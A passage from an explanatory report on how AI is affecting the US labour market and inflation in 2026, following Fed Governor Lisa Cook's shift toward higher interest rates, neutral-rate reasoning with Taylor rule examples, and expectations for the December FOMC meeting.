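The household survey could also miss a moderate increase. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer and 8% were unemployed, the rate would have to change by more than two percentage points for researchers to be confident that the change wasn't due to chance. If AI had already pushed up graduate unemployment by 2025, the rate in summer 2026 would not stand out. An earlier increase would fit Cook's observation in February that the rate had been rising for several years.

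Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that in 2026 unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely. Such work mostly happens on a computer, where AI is most capable, but employers can also move it abroad.

### Studies of the wider workforce

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracked the US mix of occupations in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). They added up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment, whether up or down, and halved the total. If programmers drop from 3% of workers to 2%, nurses rise from 3% to 4% and nothing else changes, the result is 1%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

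In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the mix of jobs changed by only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. Some of the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. The researchers concluded that AI had not visibly disrupted the labour market as a whole.

The measure doesn't account for age. If a company hires a 40-year-old programmer where it would once have hired a 23-year-old, the mix of occupations stays the same. The measure also wouldn't detect a decline in employment that affected every occupation equally, although unemployment figures would soon show one.

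Denmark has better records than the United States, because researchers there can link surveys to official data on each person's pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. The researchers compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not.

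They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. One reason is that the chatbots saved users only about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

This is the most precise of the studies, and it is good evidence that the first chatbots had little effect on people who already had jobs. It is a poor guide to late 2026 because its surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI could do a day's programming by itself. The design would also largely miss the kind of harm that appears in the American payroll data, because people who were never hired are not among a workplace's chatbot users. In addition, Danish pay depends heavily on collective agreements, which change slowly.

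The US Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers.

| | More employees | Fewer employees | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

The answers were similar for large and small firms. Information, which includes software and media, was the only industry where fewer than 92% reported no change. The answers changed little in two years, although many more firms were using AI by the second round.

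The survey counts firms, not jobs, so it can't show whether the firms that cut staff cut more jobs than the others added. An employer might answer "no change" after deciding not to replace people who left for other reasons. A translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot may blame weak business rather than AI.

Workers reported similar effects in a YouGov poll that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Around 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. People don't always know why they lost a job, and the job-loss figure can't include anyone who has never had a job.

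Fed economists reached a conclusion close to Cook's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe AI's effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed. They see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still to come. They did most of the analysis in June 2026.

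In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant impact on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The headline is premature, because Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

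### Why the totals can stay calm

A 19% shortfall would have little effect on the national unemployment rate because the group is small. Suppose 3 million people aged 22 to 25 would normally work in highly exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall would be 570,000 jobs, or about 0.3% of all jobs in the country. Many of the people affected would find other work or go back to university. If a third of them were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher, which is the smallest change the published rate can show.

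Ordinary turnover can also make large job losses from AI hard to detect. If 3% of American workers really have lost a job to AI since 2023, that is about 5 million people, or more than 100,000 a month. Employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a normal month, so AI would account for less than a tenth of those losses.

Claims for unemployment benefit, which Warsh cited in September as a sign of full employment, are a particularly bad way to detect a drop in entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never worked usually can't claim. If companies adjust to AI by hiring fewer beginners, claims can stay low for years.

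Many jobs also survive when AI takes over some of their tasks. An accountant who no longer types in invoices, for example, still advises clients. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks but perhaps not the jobs themselves. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) finds that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment.

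AI's effect on employment may only be delayed. If AI does a third of the work in a team of six, the firm could manage with four people, but it may wait for two of the six to leave. It could also take on more work and keep all six. Employment totals would look much the same at first in either case.

### Employment figures since September

About two months after Cook's speech, new data cast doubt on her description of the labour market. On 4 December, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). It also lowered its estimates for the two previous months (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

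| Change in jobs | Previous estimate | Estimate on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| September | +60,000 | +3,000 |
| October | +165,000 | +144,000 |
| November | | −6,000 |

Over the three months, employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month. Before these revisions, the average for the year to October was about 74,000, based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*. Hiring has clearly slowed, although the November figure alone means little because the margin of error on a monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs in either direction.

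Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in the month and by 1 million over the year. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, which Cook warned about in February. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. If it had not shrunk over the year and the extra million people had all been unemployed, the rate would have been just over 4.5%, an upper limit that is still not high by historical standards.

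November's job losses do not appear to have been caused by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to huge investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

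Economists found the report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, a research firm, called it "awesomely strong". He argued that employers could not add many jobs because the country was at or near full employment and few people were available to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak" and described the labour market as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

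Slow wage growth supports Long's reading. If employers were struggling to find staff, they would be offering more money, but hourly pay rose only 3% in the year to November, the slowest growth in more than five years, according to Long. Inflation was about 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought less than it had a year earlier. The most likely explanation for low unemployment is that demand for new workers and the number of people looking for work have fallen by roughly the same amount.

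Cook's claim that there was limited evidence of widespread disruption from AI has held up. So has her view that the labour market was roughly in balance, if balance means low unemployment. Her description of the market as "slowly improving" now looks less accurate, since hiring has slowed and real pay has fallen.

The national figures also don't resemble the case she described in February. A large skills mismatch should raise unemployment while employers bid up pay for the skills they lack, and by November neither had happened. Slow hiring, whatever its cause, makes it harder for young people to find a first job. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied end in June, so they don't cover the autumn slowdown.

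## What AI means for interest rates

In Oakland, Cook said the labour market appeared ready for higher interest rates, and Eastmoney reports that she called the past year's economic growth remarkably resilient. Her case for raising rates is that inflation is too high, AI is helping to spread price rises beyond the technology industry, and productivity gains will come too late to offset this in 2026. Employers, in her view, can cope with higher borrowing costs in the meantime. She concluded that the Fed had needed to raise rates in September and that its later decisions should depend on the data.

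### From holding to raising

At Stanford in May, Cook had wanted to keep rates where they were. She saw risks to both jobs and prices and thought inflation was the greater risk, but expected it to start falling within months without a rate rise. If it didn't, she was "prepared to raise rates". She would also have supported a cut if the labour market had deteriorated.

Four months later, her estimate of total inflation was the same as in May, and her estimate of core inflation was only a tenth of a point higher. Her position in May had depended on inflation falling, so its failure to fall was enough to change her mind. The risk to jobs had also shrunk. In May unemployment was 4.3%, which she described as in line with estimates of the rate at which labour supply and demand balance. By August it was 4.1%.

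| Date in 2026 | Cook's position on interest rates |
|---|---|
| 27 May | Hold, but raise if inflation does not start falling soon enough |
| July and August | Hold, and watch inflation for longer |
| 16 September | Votes with the whole committee for a quarter-point rise |
| 28 September | Defends the rise and leaves later moves to the data |
| 28 October | Votes for another quarter-point rise, but the committee holds |
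| 20 November | Calls for further rises and warns against delay |

The Commerce Department's revised figures put inflation at 3.4% in both July and August. The August figure was well below Cook's estimate, which might have softened her view, but inflation still wasn't falling.

### Raising rates without targeting chips

Cook voted to raise rates during a surge in chip prices, then said that using rates to fight inflation in one sector could be a mistake. Her vote and her statement are consistent if the rate increase was aimed at inflation in other sectors. Even excluding software, core inflation was above 2.8% in August, which gives a central bank with a 2% target reason to raise rates.

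The case for September's rate rise therefore depends less on AI than the Oakland speech might suggest. Inflation of 3.4% with unemployment of 4.1% would have been a reason to consider higher rates even without AI investment. Cook's claim that AI is broadening inflation is the least certain of her premises, because tariffs and oil were raising many of the same prices. AI matters more to the Fed's next decisions. If companies still have most of $2 trillion to spend, the Fed can't count on price pressure fading by itself, which is what Cook had hoped for in August.

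Cook said productivity gains would not arrive soon enough to offset inflationary pressure "later this year", but a rate rise in September could do little about inflation in 2026 either, because higher rates typically take a year or more to have their main effect on prices. Her case for the rise depends on productivity gains still being too small in late 2027 and early 2028, which her forecast of modest disinflation "within the next few years" doesn't establish. Waiting for the gains would still have been risky, because nobody could predict when they would arrive.

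### The neutral rate

The neutral rate is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. In February, Cook described it as a long-run concept, the rate that is consistent with maximum employment and does not cause inflation. The Fed restrains spending when its rate is above neutral and encourages spending when its rate is below neutral, even if borrowers then think they are paying a lot.

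A rise in the neutral rate makes the Fed's policy looser even if the Fed leaves its own rate unchanged. After the Fed raised rates in September, the middle of its range was 3.875%, or about 0.5% after subtracting inflation of 3.4%. If the neutral rate was also 0.5% after inflation, the Fed was neither stimulating the economy nor slowing it. If the neutral rate was 1.5%, the Fed's rate was a percentage point below it and was still stimulating an economy with too much inflation.

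The neutral rate depends on how much people want to save and how much firms want to invest. When firms want to borrow more for new projects, interest rates have to rise until savers supply the extra money or other borrowers drop out. Otherwise total spending exceeds what the economy can produce. Cook pointed out in February that companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. She thought this might mean the neutral rate was higher than before the pandemic.

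Expectations of higher income also push interest rates up. A 30-year-old who thinks AI will double her pay by 50 has less reason to save now. Michael Barr, another Fed governor, made both this argument and the one about investment in a February 2026 speech, and concluded that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to lower interest rates. Low consumer confidence in September suggests that few households were expecting raises like that, so investment probably matters more for now.

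Cook also said AI could later lower the neutral rate. Once the productivity gains have largely arrived, companies may no longer need to invest so heavily. AI could also shift income towards already well-off people, who tend to save more of it.

To see how much inequality might matter, suppose AI moves 1% of American output, about $300 billion a year, from households that save 5% of any extra income to households that save 40%. Saving would rise by 35% of that amount, or $105 billion a year. This would pay for more than a quarter of data centre investment at the $370 billion yearly rate that Fed economists forecast for the second quarter of 2026. A shift of this size would lower the neutral rate, but it would probably take years, while the investment is already happening.

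If AI raises productivity growth only temporarily, growth and the neutral rate can later return to normal. Jefferson's argument that AI could raise interest rates even if inflation fell assumes growth stays higher, so firms keep finding profitable projects. In the simplest textbook models, a lasting one-percentage-point increase in growth raises the neutral rate by about a point. By that rule, Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect, less than 0.1 points a year, would hardly change the neutral rate, while Aghion and Bunel's would raise it by about 0.7 points.

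Estimates of the current neutral rate are too imprecise to settle much. In December 2025 the median Fed policymaker put the long-run federal funds rate at 3%, which implies a neutral rate of 1% after subtracting 2% inflation. Statistical models run by the regional Fed banks produced estimates in 2025 ranging from a little under 1% to nearly 2%, each with a wide margin of error. These models infer the neutral rate from past growth, inflation and interest rates, so their estimates are slow to reflect a recent change such as the AI boom.

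The Minneapolis Fed found that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, but this does not rule out a higher neutral rate. Interest rates rose a lot over those years, which normally reduces investment. If firms are investing the same share despite higher rates, their demand for funds has probably increased.

### A Taylor rule illustration

The Stanford economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula in 1993 for setting the policy rate. Cook did not use it in Oakland, and the FOMC does not follow it, but it is a convenient way to see how much the neutral rate matters:

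policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. With a neutral rate of 1%, inflation of 3.4% and no output gap, the rule gives 1 + 3.4 + 0.7, or 5.1%. With a neutral rate of 1.5%, it gives 5.6%. The midpoint of the Fed's actual range was 3.875%, more than a percentage point below the lower figure.

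The choice of inflation measure changes the result at least as much as the neutral rate does. The table uses figures for August 2026 and assumes no output gap.

| Inflation measure | Neutral rate 0.5% | Neutral rate 1% | Neutral rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total PCE, 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Core PCE, 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Core PCE without software, about 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
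| Core consumer price index, 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The third row most closely matches Cook's distinction between technology prices and other prices. If the neutral rate is 1%, that row supports one more quarter-point rise, and perhaps a second. The Fed sets its inflation goal using the PCE index, though anyone who prefers the consumer price index could argue from the bottom row that the Fed had already done enough.

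The rule also shows why Warsh and Jefferson could both be right about productivity. It lowers the policy rate by 1.5 points for each point that inflation falls. If AI cut inflation by half a point and raised the neutral rate by 0.7 points, the lower inflation would take 0.75 points off the policy rate and the higher neutral rate would add 0.7 back, so borrowers would notice almost no difference.

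If Cook is right about the timing, AI could push interest rates up first and down later. Investment during the buildout raises both inflation and the neutral rate, and each is a reason for higher rates. A few years later, productivity gains may lower inflation while investment slows and the neutral rate falls, so rates could come down a long way.

### The October decision

In their September forecasts, Fed officials as a group expected at least one more rate rise before the end of 2026. When Cook spoke in Oakland, futures prices implied a more than 70% chance that it would come in October, according to Eastmoney.

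On 28 October the FOMC kept its target range at 3.75% to 4%, as most investors by then expected. Irwin (2026) reports in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that the FOMC said "the accumulation of more information" would help it decide what policy was needed. The committee also upgraded its description of economic growth from "solid" to "strong", which is odd given that it decided to wait.

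Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack voted for a quarter-point rise. It was Cook's first dissent since joining the Fed in 2022. A governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since October 1992, according to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026). Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed who used to work at the Richmond Fed, told Gioino that Cook's vote surprised her but Hammack's did not.

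Warsh told reporters that most members thought the "monetary medicine" was "starting to work some", though they had reached no firm conclusions. The inflation data gave little support for that view. Annual consumer price inflation rose from 3.4% in August to 3.7% in September, according to EconoTimes' *Fed’s 10-2 Rate Hold Keeps December Hike Expectations in Focus* (2026). Analysts expected September's PCE figures, due the next morning, to show a rate of 3.6%. Ullrich's colleague Aubrey Woessner found the pause "a bit hard to square" with the Fed's repeated promises to restore stable prices.

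The minutes contain a better argument for waiting. 杨 (2026) reports in *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护* that members who supported the pause saw value in more data, and some thought spacing out the rises would do little harm as long as investors understood that rates were still heading up. Mortgage and bond rates depend on what investors expect the Fed to do over several years, so if investors are confident of a rise in December, long-term loans become more expensive before the Fed acts.

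The direct cost of waiting was small. An extra quarter-point of interest on a $1 million loan comes to about $290 over the six weeks between the two meetings. The disagreement was mostly about whether the public would see the pause as patience or weak resolve.

### Cook's speech in Santiago

The next consumer price report came out on 10 November and showed that prices had again risen faster than economists expected. Rugaber reports that this led many committee members to signal support for further interest rate rises, including one in December.

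Cook explained her dissent on 20 November in her keynote at the Central Bank of Chile's annual conference in Santiago, which the Fed published as *Speech by Governor Cook on the U.S. economy in global context* (2026). She said the committee might have been able to be patient in other circumstances, but inflation was too high and had been above target for too long. The data since September, including the previous week's report, had given her little sign that it was falling. She described growth as strong and accelerating, and the labour market as solid, according to Eastmoney's November report.

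Cook's main worry was that the public would come to expect high inflation and the Fed would respond too slowly. It might then have to raise rates further and faster, which would strain the financial system and do avoidable harm to households.

This was a clear change of tone from Oakland, where Cook had said the next move would depend on the data. She also put more weight on the risk that inflation expectations would become unanchored, which had not yet happened. Ullrich said in October that expectations had been creeping up but called it "pretty incredible" that they had stayed so well anchored. Cook's argument is reasonable as a case for insurance. An unnecessary rate rise can be reversed at the next meeting, although it may have put some people out of work by then, while lost trust in the Fed could take years to rebuild.

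Her remarks on AI are harder to reconcile with the earlier speech in Oakland, where she warned against using interest rates to target narrow sectors. According to 杨, she argued that the current range was not high enough to restrain inflation and, in particular, was doing little to restrain the AI investment boom. The two positions are consistent if she sees AI investment as part of total demand, which the Fed is supposed to manage, and changes in chip prices as relative price changes, which it should leave alone.

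But slowing a boom that may hardly respond to interest rates is still difficult in practice. The less it responds, the higher rates have to go, and the more of the burden falls on people buying homes and cars.

Cook did not say what the Fed should do in December. She gave the speech while President Trump was trying to dismiss her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court had sided with her over an earlier attempt, and the White House had now arranged a closed hearing. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote that she would not take part unless the White House changed some of the procedures, including how the two sides share evidence. Trump wants lower rates and has often accused governors appointed by President Biden, including Cook, of blocking them for political reasons. Her record in 2026 doesn't look political, since all twelve members voted for September's rate increase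 and several of her colleagues had come to support another by the time she spoke.

### Other officials' views

Most officials who discussed the subject in November agreed with Cook that AI was adding to inflation, but they differed on how quickly to act.

Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed was among the most worried. On 19 November he called inflation "borderline disturbingly high" and said the AI boom was contributing to the risk of overheating. In CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026), he linked AI investment indirectly to rising prices for services, which is a broader claim than linking it to chip prices. He warned that the economy's capacity might not keep up with demand, according to EconoTimes' *Goolsbee Links AI Investment to Risk of U.S. Economy Overheating* (2026). Goolsbee had earlier been hopeful about AI and productivity.

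Philip Jefferson spoke about the same risk on the same day, at a conference in Brazil. Six days earlier, he had said that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", but that investment was already putting pressure on resources and prices, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). Jefferson still voted for the October pause, so an official can share Cook's view of AI without agreeing with her on how fast to change rates.

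Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, said the economy was in a "technology-driven growth boom". In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR’s Policy Forum* (2026), given at Stanford on 12 November, she showed a century of productivity growth averaged over ten-year periods. Electrification produced a large and lasting increase and the internet a smaller one. She said AI did not look "quite there", though enthusiasts had said it would beat electrification. She wanted policymakers to investigate what AI was doing now rather than just assume it would turn out well.

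On 23 November, John Williams of the New York Fed named AI demand, tariffs and geopolitical conflict as three causes of inflation. *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he thought the effect of existing tariffs had largely passed, but that a further acceleration in AI investment could put more pressure on prices, especially of semiconductors. If he is right about tariffs, they are becoming a weaker explanation for high inflation, and AI and energy must account for more of it.

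Christopher Waller, another governor, went further than Cook and set out a case for raising rates by half a point in December, 杨 reports.

Warsh did not discuss AI's effect on inflation in his San Francisco speech of 16 November, or say what the Fed should do next. The omission was conspicuous because his colleagues had spent the previous week blaming data centres for the rising cost of chips, electricity and copper. But it is only weak evidence that he disagrees with them. If the chair said three weeks before a meeting that AI was raising inflation, he would be telling investors how he meant to vote. Warsh had also supported September's rate rise.

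Goolsbee and Daly don't vote in 2026 but will in 2027, when Hammack loses her vote. Cook will then need new allies if she still wants to move faster than the majority.

### The case against further rises

After the report of job losses in November, Seema Shah, chief global strategist at Principal Asset Management, warned against seeing a trend in one volatile figure. But she wrote that investors were already asking how much more tightening the economy could absorb, and could not easily ignore the report (quoted in Saphir, 2026, *Fed seen sticking to rate hike next week*).

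Slow pay growth is a better argument for stopping than that one jobs figure. Hourly pay rose only 3% in the year to November. If productivity is growing by about 2% a year, unit labour costs are rising by about 1%, too slowly to sustain inflation of more than 3%. The rest of the inflation must come from energy, imports, technology and profit margins. Higher interest rates do little directly about the first three. There is also no sign yet in the pay figures of the wage-price spiral that Cook wants to insure against.

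Higher rates would also do the most harm to businesses that are already weak. Williams describes a "two-track" economy, in which AI investment and wealthy households support growth while house building and investment in non-AI structures have weakened. He put growth in 2026 at about 2.75%, up from roughly 2% in 2025, so the strong track has more than made up for the weak one. A rate rise that barely affects data centres could reduce house building further, and the resulting shortage of homes would eventually raise rents.

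Duprey objects instead that higher borrowing costs could force AI companies to cut their investment, removing one of the economy's main sources of growth. This objection and the complaint that AI companies ignore interest rates can't both be fully true. If higher rates do slow the buildout, they also ease the pressure on electricians and power supplies that worries Cook.

A weaker stock market may already be restraining demand, as higher interest rates would. According to 杨, the prospect of consecutive rate rises had been weighing on Wall Street for weeks by the time Cook spoke in Santiago. If share prices stay down, the wealth effect will add less to spending. On 20 November, Cook thought financial conditions were still loose.

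An opponent of further rises can also use the Fed's own forecast to argue that policy is already tight. In September policymakers expected PCE inflation of 2.3% in 2027. Borrowers will repay their loans in future dollars, so expected inflation is arguably the right figure to subtract from the policy rate. That gives a rate of about 1.6% after inflation, which is above most estimates of the neutral rate. The Taylor rule with inflation of 2.3% gives a policy rate of less than 3.5%.

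Each policymaker forecasts inflation assuming that the Fed sets interest rates appropriately, and most of them thought that would require at least one more rise. They expect inflation of 2.3% if the Fed does more, so the forecast isn't evidence that the Fed has done enough. The forecast also predates two months of disappointing inflation data.

These objections are more persuasive against a long series of rises than against one in December. Unemployment was 4.0% in November and inflation was well over a percentage point above target, so another quarter-point rise would be modest. By the spring, the effects of September's rise should be easier to see. If hiring is still this weak then and pay still rising by only 3%, the Fed would have good reason to stop raising rates.

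### Expectations for the December meeting

At 10 a.m. in Washington on 4 December, market prices implied a 94.6% chance that the FOMC would raise rates by a quarter of a point at its meeting on 8 and 9 December, to a range of 4% to 4.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026). They also implied a 5.4% chance of a half-point rise, down from 7.5% a day earlier, and essentially no chance of another pause.

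These odds come from futures contracts, whose value depends on the average federal funds rate in a given month, and they can change quickly. At the end of September they implied a rate rise in October, but the Fed didn't raise rates that month. The odds for December were much higher, though, and the meeting was only days away.

The jobs report had a larger effect on expectations for 2027. Saphir reports that investors expected three more quarter-point rises in 2027 before it came out, and only two afterwards. With December's rise, two more would take the range to between 4.5% and 4.75%. The midpoint is close to what the Taylor rule gives for core inflation of 3% and a neutral rate of 1%.
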